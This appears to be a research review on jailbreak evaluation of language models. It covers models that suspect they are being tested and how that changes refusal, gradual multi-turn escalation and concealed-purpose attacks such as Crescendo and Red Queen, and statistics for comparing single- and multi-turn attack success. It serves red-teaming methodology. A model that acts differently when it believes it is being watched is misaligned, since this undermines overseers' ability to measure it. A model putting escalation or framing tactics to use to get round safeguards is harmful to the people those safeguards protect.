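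When Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened the pattern, the rate at which Qwen3 stated suspicion of a test on 100 HarmBench requests rose from 13% to 64%. When they weakened it, the rate fell to zero. Neither change significantly affected compliance on HarmBench or on their own paired requests. In other harmful tasks, strengthening the pattern increased compliance when the task was plainly hypothetical. When the task included realistic details, the effect varied by model, and weakening the pattern doubled Qwen3's compliance.

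The results may be mixed partly because the edit changed more than one belief about the situation. Strengthening QwQ's suspicion of a test also raised the share of HarmBench answers that treated the scenario as unreal from 28% to 59%. The passages used to train the probe may also be a problem, because QwQ carried out the task in 16% of the cases the suspicious passages came from, compared with 39% for the other passages. The probe may therefore have partly learned to detect the decision to refuse.

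In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate suspicion from refusal. They ranked a model's neurons, its individual computing units, by how differently they behaved in sentences where the model said it suspected a test and in other sentences from the same reasoning. They then fixed the highest-ranked neurons at their average value for the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the rate of stated suspicion from between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

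QwQ-32B also refused less often, mostly for reasons other than the loss of the suspicious sentences. Feng and colleagues looked at questions where the model stated no suspicion before or after the change. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusal on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. These responses had no suspicious text to remove, so the change must have affected refusal in another way.

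Part of that route was direct. The average difference between a model's activations when it refuses and when it complies gives a refusal direction, and moving the activations along it makes refusal more or less likely. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment while protecting this direction. If o is a layer's original output, Δ is the change from fixing the neurons, and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the protected output is

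o + Δ − (r · Δ) r

The last term subtracts the part of the change that lies along r. For example, if refusal were the first of two coordinates and the change were (−3, 4), the protected version would apply only (0, 4).

With this protection, stated suspicion stayed low and about half of the lost refusals returned. On SORRY-Bench, Feng and colleagues attribute 48–57% of the fall in refusal to the refusal direction and 4–10% to the missing text, which they can't distinguish from zero. The remaining 39–47% could come from unstated suspicion or any other internal change. These shares are approximate, since a simpler estimate of the refusal direction put its share at 35% and 55%. The text's share is small partly because missing text can only matter in answers that would have contained a suspicion.

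An evaluator who suppresses test suspicion and then sees more harmful answers may therefore have weakened refusal directly. Suspicion and refusal are at least partly separable. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, fixing only 1,000 neurons in QwQ greatly reduced stated suspicion but left refusal near its original level. However, all of this study's evidence on refusal comes from QwQ, and Aranguri and Bloom's result for Kimi suggests that the text may matter more in other models.

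### Whether a probe detects tests or their format

Researchers often train probes for test awareness to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chats. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B, then had another model rewrite ordinary user questions as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as tests, but none of the items from a conversational test set. Rewriting user questions in an academic tone without changing their structure made almost no difference, so the probe was reacting to layout.

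When Devbunova included both formats on both sides of the training data, the error on rewritten questions fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognized every conversational test item. This is encouraging, but those items all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset.

Neither probe classified any AdvBench or HarmBench request as a test. This seems to count against the idea that models refuse these requests because they recognize an evaluation, but I would not put much weight on it in either direction. The probes' training examples of tests were mainly school-style questions, and a harmful request in free-form prose looks more like a chat.

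The format objection applies less to the experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem and by Feng and colleagues, because both groups identified suspicion from what the model wrote. Feng and colleagues also compared sentences within the same answer, so the prompt was identical. Probes in general may face a different objection. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two probes for the same concept agree much less when they come from differently framed prompts than when they come from separate halves of one set. A result that depends on a single probe should therefore be reproduced with other prompts before anyone relies on it.

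### Whether test awareness is a single ability

Recognizing a test, changing behavior because of it and having an internal signal for it may be only loosely connected in a model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on up to 37 open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures was significant. It was a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between how well a model detects tests and how well it resists the framing of a harmful request. A detection score may therefore help predict how framing affects a model's answers, but it can't replace the other measures.

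They also gave 35 models the same 200 HarmBench requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The first drop fits the idea that suspicion of a test raises refusal, but both statements may simply make the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

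Most of these effects were too small to detect in individual models. Of 140 combinations of model and introduction, 21 showed a significant change when a judge model scored the answers, and only 1 did when the researchers scored them by matching keywords.

Steering can change the mix of suspicions in a model's answers as well as the amount, so a single figure for suspicion can hide part of its effect. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data that code handles) to Python code when it recognized a test. They then changed its activations so that it coded during a test as it would in normal use. Zhuang and Aranguri applied a vector from that work to Qwen3-32B in the direction that should increase test suspicion. Among answers that stated a suspicion, the share that mentioned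 only a safety test fell from 44% to 19%, while the share that mentioned only an ability test doubled to 57%.

### Suspicion that the model does not state

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion that affects its answer without appearing in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied this with models they had trained to use type hints more often in test-like settings. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller one based on Qwen3.5 did so 65 points more often. This shows that a difference in behavior can remain without any detectable mention of a test, but not how often that happens in models without such training.

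Heidari and colleagues measured both kinds of signal in six ordinary open models. At its best layer, a probe distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign of suspicion, and the probe's score hardly predicted which ones did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no higher than for a random direction. The models could have suspected a test without saying so, or the probe could have been responding to format. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction made the models mention tests more often, so the probe's signal has some connection with suspicion.

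### What to record and compare

If the model's reasoning is available, a tester should check it for suspicion of a test in every answer, using separate labels for a test of ability, a test of safety, a suspected attacker and an unreal scenario. One answer can have several labels. The tester should then report the refusal rate for all answers, for those with stated suspicion and for those without, both pooled across prompts and averaged by prompt. This takes a large sample, because if 10 out of 100 answers contain a stated suspicion, the standard error of their refusal rate can be as high as 16 percentage points.

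The refusal rate among answers without stated suspicion is still not an estimate of the rate in real use. Those answers may come disproportionately from milder prompts, and in some the model may have suspected a test without saying so. For a better estimate, the tester needs a realistic version of each benchmark request with the same aim, level of detail and explicitness about harm. Only the signs of a test should change, such as placeholder web addresses or a rigid answer template. Abdelnabi and Salem's paired requests are a good starting point because each pair differs in a single detail. Making the same changes to a few harmless requests would show whether the editing itself affects refusal.

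If the model refuses both versions equally often, suspicion of a test is unlikely to explain much of the refusal, provided that the realistic version is more convincing. If the model refuses the realistic version less often and also says less often that it suspects a test, suspicion becomes a more plausible explanation. If only the refusals fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have suspected a test without saying so or may have found the realistic request more legitimate.

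## Comparing a sudden harmful request with a gradual approach

A model that refuses a harmful request in a new chat may answer the same request after a long, friendly conversation. To isolate the effect of the conversation, a tester can send the same request alone, after a harmless, unrelated conversation, and after messages that lead towards it, and compare the responses.

### Holding the final request fixed

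If each word below stands for the share of harmful answers in that kind of chat, then

gradual − alone = (unrelated − alone) + (gradual − unrelated)

The difference between "unrelated" and "alone" is the effect of having any earlier conversation, including its length and any tendency for the model to keep helping once it has started. The difference between "gradual" and "unrelated" is the effect of the conversation's subject and direction. Suppose the shares are 10% alone, 16% after an unrelated chat and 40% after a gradual approach (invented figures). The gradual conversation adds 30 points, 6 of which an unrelated chat would also have added. A harmless conversation on the same subject that never escalates is a useful fourth condition, because it separates the effect of the subject from that of the escalation.

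The final message has to make sense on its own, so it can't refer to the model's earlier replies. Many real attacks do refer to them, which means this design probably understates what such attacks can achieve. A tester should also keep the conversations in which the model refused early, because dropping them would leave mostly those in which it was already inclined to help.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, applied much of this design to nine commercial models. Each of the 60 final requests asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Every model received each request ten times per condition, and an answer counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed. The compliance rates for five of the models were:

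| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question on the same subject | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. Earlier conversation can therefore make a model less willing to help, so the results depend on which baseline is used. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol complied slightly more often after refusing a larger request than after the harmless question, but much less often than when the request came alone.

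The right-hand column reverses gradual escalation, since the user asks for too much and then retreats to a smaller request. It also helps test whether a refusal makes a model wary of what follows. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying after its own refusal, while Opus 5 complied more than twice as often. All nine models complied less after refusing a request on a different subject than after refusing a larger version of the same request, so the retreat itself seems to have mattered.

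These requests were for opinions rather than dangerous help. When Jordan used requests from public test sets that the models had refused, starting with a larger version and then retreating to the original produced no significant gain in any model. The experiment also didn't include an unrelated harmless conversation for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop after a harmless question came from the shared subject.

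### Seven models with and without the earlier messages

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, compared a gradual approach with its last message alone, using requests with harmful aims. GPT-5 wrote 1,500 scenarios of five messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each model received either all five messages in order or only the fifth. The attack success rates were:

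| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
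| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the conversation history raised the rate by about 32 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and by 15 for GPT-5, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last message included a professional reason for asking in both conditions, so the gap does not come from adding an excuse only in the longer version. However, the longer version also included that reason in the message before, and the repetition may have made it more convincing.

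Newer models have since replaced all seven. The GPT-4o versions date from July and November 2024, and the three GPT-5 versions from August 2025. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and was already old when Kumarappan and Mujoo tested it. The results are better evidence that conversation history can matter than that any one company's current models are the safest.

The judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time. The reported error counts imply that this figure comes from roughly 300 answers, only about 34 of them real jailbreaks, whereas the experiment produced 21,000 final answers. The instructions for judging offensive content are a bigger problem because they required the judge to count any answer with quotation marks or double asterisks as a success, on the theory that it must be the requested article. Double asterisks are also the usual markup for bold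 type. Kumarappan and Mujoo say that this did not materially affect the trends, but the offensive-content columns deserve little weight.

Gemini's low rates reflect Google's service as a whole and may not show much about how the model itself treats a conversation. Google's safety filter sometimes blocked a request before the model wrote anything, and the researchers counted those cases as refusals.

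Kumarappan and Mujoo had no control conversation, so the length of the chat could in principle explain the increase. Jordan's results make this less likely. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless question on the same subject cut GPT-5 mini's compliance by 34.5 points, while Kumarappan and Mujoo's four escalating messages doubled the same model version's rate of harmful answers on illegal activities. This comparison is only suggestive because the requests were so different. *ALTSTEER* (2026) ran a closer test, putting a harmless related question and its answer before harmful requests. An internal signal associated with refusal activated for 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% when they came alone. The experiment did not measure the model's answers.

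The five-message template also came from trial and error, with Kumarappan and Mujoo keeping the versions that worked best. During these trials, they noticed that refusals increased when the messages mentioned the sensitive topic more often. A conversation can apparently make harm either more or less obvious, depending on how the attacker writes it.

### What Crescendo and Red Queen changed

Researchers began to study gradual escalation as a distinct type of attack in 2024, when Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced Crescendo. The models they attacked, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, have since been replaced by newer ones.

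*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a small experiment that changed one part of a gradual approach at a time. The goal was to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two lead-up questions, the final request succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without the first question, the rate fell to 17.3%. With both questions but a final request that named the word outright, it fell below 1%.

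The last figure shows that plainer wording almost eliminated the effect of the build-up, even though the preceding conversation and the aim were the same. Both the history and how obvious the harm was affected the result, so a tester who finds that a gradual conversation succeeds should not assume that the history alone was responsible. A swear word is a mild test, though, and results might differ for a more dangerous aim.

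Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, varied the number of messages and the concealment of purpose separately. In the concealed version, the user claims to be preventing a crime that someone else is planning. The concealed single message contains all the text that the user otherwise spreads over three messages. Averaging the published attack success rates over the ten models gives:

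| | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| Open purpose | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Concealed purpose | 32.0% | 39.8% |

Concealing the purpose without adding messages raised the rate on every model, by between 10 and 64 percentage points. Adding messages without concealment had almost no effect on average. When the purpose was concealed, spreading the text over three messages raised the rate on seven models and lowered it on three. The rate rose from 64.7% to 87.6% for GPT-4o but fell from 36.8% to 13.4% for Llama 3 8B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble following a complex dialogue, and they found in manual checks that some small models produced meaningless plans.

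The comparison is less direct when the user states the harmful purpose openly, because the user in the three-message version repeated a blunt request and received a stock reply each time. This tests repetition, and an open request that becomes more serious step by step might draw harmful answers more often. Adding messages did not consistently increase harmful answers. GPT-4o gave them in 87.6% of the three-message scenarios, 73.4% of the four-message ones and 85.2% of the five-message ones. The longer scenarios also contained extra questions or details, so the number of messages alone would not have explained even a clear trend.

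These models are also obsolete, but the design is still useful. Jiang and colleagues found a rise of about 35 points from the blunt request to the conversation, and most of that rise already appeared with the concealed single message. Without that comparison, they could have attributed the whole rise to the conversation.

### Whether refusal weakens steadily or all at once

A gradual attack could wear down a model's caution a little with each message, or one message could make most of the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, describe a conversation as a path through hidden states. On one side of a boundary the model refuses, and on the other it complies. The reply at turn t is

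r(t) = M(H(t − 1), p(t))

where M is the model, p(t) is the new message and H(t − 1) is the conversation up to that point. Each reply then becomes part of the history and affects the next one. Li and colleagues use the hidden state only to interpret their results, and their experiments change the visible history.

GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how seriously it violated policy. A conversation counted as a safety failure if any reply within seven turns scored 5. On HarmBench requests, between 74% and 96% of conversations were safety failures, depending on the model. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 3, all now outdated.

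Those rates reflect much more than the effect of conversation history. The method also softened the wording, gave the conversation a professional role and retried after setbacks. It replaced refusals in the recorded history with harmless text, so the tested model could not see its earlier refusals, which it would see in an ordinary chat. When Li and colleagues removed the accumulated history, the failure rate for Llama 3 8B on another test set fell by 25.5%, more than after any other single change. But roughly 70% of the conversations still failed, down from 94%, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history.

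Their fixed-request experiment is better evidence that the conversation history affects compliance. They kept the last request the same and changed what came before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier scenes, shortened them or inserted a refusal. Shuffling preserves the content and length, so neither can explain the drop after shuffling. But it also makes the story less coherent, and a model might react to that rather than to the lost escalation. Inserted refusals had more effect near the end of the history than near the beginning, unless they replaced the opening scene. In this setting, a visible refusal made later compliance less likely, unlike in Jordan's results for Opus 5.

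Li and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of Llama 3 8B pointed in the direction associated with refusal. They report both a steady internal drift and an abrupt crossing of a threshold.

| Point in the conversation | Strength of the refusal signal |
|---|---|
| Original request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.01 |

The signal falls at every step, but 94% of the total fall comes at the first, which looks much more like a sudden change than a steady decline. At that step, the method also replaces the blunt request with softer wording and a professional role, so the drop may come mostly from the framing and little from the conversation. Whether such signals show what the model has recognized is a separate problem. The measurements come from one small model and do not establish a general threshold.

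Individual conversations can mislead, because a change from refusal to compliance looks abrupt even if the probability of compliance has risen slowly. A tester should insert the same final request after one, two, three or more steps, in separate copies of the conversation, and repeat each version many times. A gradual rise in the share of harmful answers would suggest that the model's resistance weakens steadily. A jump at the same step across many scenarios would suggest a threshold, unless that step also introduced a new excuse or milder wording.

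### Noticing a change of subject

A sudden harmful request often falls outside the scope of the conversation, and a model might refuse it partly for that reason. A gradual approach would remove that cue. *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice requests outside a fixed purpose. It gave 21 assistants, such as one for booking medical appointments, written rules about what to answer and what to refuse.

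The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions. In the disguised version, another model rewrote each question to resemble the assistant's normal work while keeping the answer the same. A question about fractions, for instance, became one about a customer's transaction. Results in English for six of the 26 models were:

| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
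|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, refused fewer of the disguised questions, in some cases far fewer, much as benign framing reduces refusals of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more of them, possibly because some seemed to involve customer records or transactions, which the assistants' rules barred them from handling. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model noticed the change of subject.

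Lei and colleagues also measured how often models refused off-topic questions after answering one disguised off-topic question. A human-resources assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B had refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 68.9% of disguised ones, but afterward it refused only 53.0% and 2.8%. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74.2% to 23.3%.

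Earlier on-topic questions had a milder effect in a separate test with a banking assistant. They changed the outcome for one set of off-topic questions in about 3–6% of cases with Gemma and Mistral, and in none with Qwen3. The disguised attacks succeeded more often as the number of on-topic questions grew, especially against Gemma. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different assistants, but an earlier lapse seems to have mattered more than earlier on-topic questions.

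Lei and colleagues treat failure on harmless off-topic questions as a sign that safety guardrails may fail too. Their experiment doesn't test this because it contains no harmful requests. An exam question is off-limits only because the developer gave the assistant a narrow job. A model may recognize that the question is off-topic and answer it anyway because the answer is harmless. In a general-purpose chatbot, a harmless change of subject shouldn't cause a refusal.

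A harmful request can also stay on topic. Someone could ask a pharmacy assistant about medicines and gradually turn to using them to poison a relative. GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions here, but Kumarappan and Mujoo's escalating conversations raised its rate of harmful answers. Those conversations stayed on one subject, so noticing a change of subject would have helped little.

### Varying the size of the jump

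A sudden harmful request can succeed without any build-up if it is given a plausible purpose. In *ADVERSA*, both successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and the only one on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the first message. All three presented the request as legitimate research or technical work. The study ran only five conversations per model, too few to estimate reliably how common this is.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), the most closely related work, reviews multi-turn attacks and reports its own experiments, some of which examine how the shape of the escalation affects an attack's success. The results suggest that how an attacker organizes a conversation matters more than matching increases in its length or number of queries. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the size of the jump in harm.

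No published experiment seems to vary the change in subject and the change in severity independently. A tester could do so by writing two equally long, equally harmless lead-up conversations for each final request, one on the same subject as the request and one on a different subject. A second pair, split by subject in the same way, would be closer to the final request in severity.

The tester should also end the same conversations with a harmless request. If a change of subject lowers compliance with both harmless and harmful requests, the model is probably reacting to the interruption. If it lowers compliance only with harmful ones, it may be making the harm easier to notice. Refusal rates near 0% or 100% would hide either effect, so the tester should choose final requests that the model sometimes refuses when they are sent alone.

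## Comparing one-message and many-message attacks fairly

When researchers send the same final request with and without a preceding conversation, each version gets one chance to succeed. More often, they compare a one-message attack with a whole conversation, in which the attacker usually gets more chances.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations, published an early example in August 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported that people attacking by hand over several messages succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against models with extra defenses. Automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defenses. The published collection contains 537 jailbreaks with 2,912 messages in total, or about 5.4 per jailbreak.

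The two rates differ in who attacked as well as in how many messages they sent. A person may be better than a program at finding a weakness, even with one message. Attributing the difference to the number of messages would also require results for people limited to one message, or for a program allowed several. The researchers partly allowed for extra attempts by including a combined automated attack, which counted as successful if any of six automated attacks worked. But the 537 conversations are all jailbreaks, so the collection alone can't show how many failed conversations it took to produce them.

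### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

The largest recent comparison comes from the networking company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total) and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The results for nine of the models were:

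| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
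| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The five Claude models had rates of 2.19–3.64% for single prompts and 11.16–16.20% for multi-turn attacks.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts against all three of Amazon's Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models. Extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Cisco's single prompts were already attacks, many built on templates such as paraphrase or impersonation, and the Nova models may have been unusually weak against those templates. The subjects may have differed too. Single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract hidden instructions. Conley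 and Chang don't say they matched requests between the two tests, and they call their design comparative rather than causal.

Grok provides a cleaner comparison because Cisco ran the same model through the same tests with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points and that of single-prompt attacks by 10.17. The higher starting rate for multi-turn attacks doesn't fully explain their larger drop, since their odds of success fell by a factor of about 10, compared with about 1.6 for single-prompt attacks. If other models respond the same way, a tester who turns reasoning off will overstate how much conversations add to an attack's success. But this result covers only one model and doesn't show how reasoning helped.

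Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Across all models in this test, Crescendo-style gradual escalation had the lowest success rate, 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, 29.89%. Within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

Small differences between models in the multi-turn test may reflect chance or labeling errors. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error for a rate near 25% is about 4 percentage points if the attacks are independent. But each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and if those attacks always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be closer to 9 points. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's testing without rechecking them, and do not report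 how often those labels were wrong.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. In its post about the report, it argues that companies need protection outside the model and names its own product, AI Defense. It also cites its earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts, and 92.78% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Cisco concludes that weakness to multi-turn attacks is a structural property of current models. Every model in the newer study failed against some multi-turn attacks, but the Nova results show that these attacks are not always more effective than single prompts.

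### What extra attempts can do on their own

By the formula for independent tries given earlier, five attempts with a 5% chance each produce at least one harmful answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

That is more than four times the rate for a single attempt, without any effect of the conversation itself.

Extra attempts alone could explain several of Cisco's gaps between one-message and many-message success rates. If each attempt succeeded independently at the single-prompt rate, about 10 attempts would raise the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning, 5 to 7 attempts would close the gap. Conley and Chang do not say how many messages an attack contained, so we can't tell from their report whether the attackers had that many chances.

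The same calculation seems to explain all of another large gap. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports success rates of 35% with one message and 86% within five. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The paper attributes the improvement to the attack's ability to adapt and to a gradual weakening of the model's defenses, but the two rates alone don't support either explanation.

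They don't rule it out either, because the calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. If request i succeeds with probability p(i) on each attempt, the expected share of requests with at least one success in K attempts is

1 − average of (1 − p(i))^K

The average success rate on the first attempt does not determine this figure. In the invented cases below, it is always 5%.

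| How the 5% arises | After 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 22.6% | 92.3% |
| One request in 10 succeeds half the time, the rest never | 5% | 9.7% | 10% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The simple formula gives the largest rise that repeating an attempt unchanged could produce from a given average. With AutoAdv's 35%, the true figure for five repeated attempts could be from 35% to 88%. For the same reason, the attempt counts calculated for Cisco's models are minimums.

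A more realistic model lets the chance of success vary smoothly between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance of success is α / (α + β). Under this assumption, the chance of at least one success in K attempts at the same request is

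1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + K − 1) / (α + β + K − 1)]

Each factor is the chance of another failure, given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors increase because repeated failure suggests the request is hard. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, for example, the average success rate is 5%, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 13.7%, not 22.6%.

The messages in a conversation are also not independent attempts. The attacker adapts, an earlier refusal can make the model more or less cautious, as in Jordan's experiment, and many early messages only prepare for a later request. The formula can therefore show that extra attempts might explain a gap, but subtracting its result from a multi-turn rate would not give the effect of the conversation.

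### Asking again without changing anything

Researchers can measure the effect of repetition directly by sending the same request many times in new chats. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B and 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. They sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request, at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and the judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for a single answer to each of these requests and 88% for the best jailbreak, which also had about 50 attempts.

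So repetition alone did almost as well as the best jailbreak, although the two experiments used different judges. Some of the requests were also fairly harmless. For example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would barely count as a safety failure.

In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers to 100 other requests. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which can add up over 49 attempts. A tester should therefore use the same randomness settings for both kinds of attack.

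Repetition also gives the judge more opportunities to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is about 63%, assuming that the errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment in which this probably happened. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 100 answers to each. With a single answer per request, none of their three judges had found a success. After 100 answers, the results were:

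| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

Some of the answers counted as successes by keyword were incoherent, but the person who checked the answers still found harmful ones for roughly 21 requests that the model had refused when asked once. At least for this 2023 model, a single refusal is weak evidence that it will keep refusing. Neither repetition experiment tested newer models, which may have far fewer requests with a small chance of success.

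### How budgets and judges change the results

If extra attempts explain much of a multi-turn attack's success, cutting its budget should weaken it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested this with five published multi-turn attacks and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attack first ran in roughly its original form, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. They also rescored the answers, counting a success only if three judges agreed. For GPT-5, the success rates were:

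| Attack | Original budget, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Three of the attacks lost between 20 and 35 points when they had fewer exchanges, so much of their original success came from continued searching. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, the two that rely most on gradual escalation, hardly changed. This pattern also held for GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. Most of the success of Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door must therefore come from something other than many retries. That could be gradual escalation, but it could also be milder wording, which would still help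 with fewer exchanges.

For some attacks, the choice of judge affected the measured success rate even more than the budget did. Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. That requirement can also reject real successes, so the lower figure isn't necessarily correct. But a reader who compared the first column with someone else's single-message results could easily conclude that an attack was strong when the judge was just lenient.

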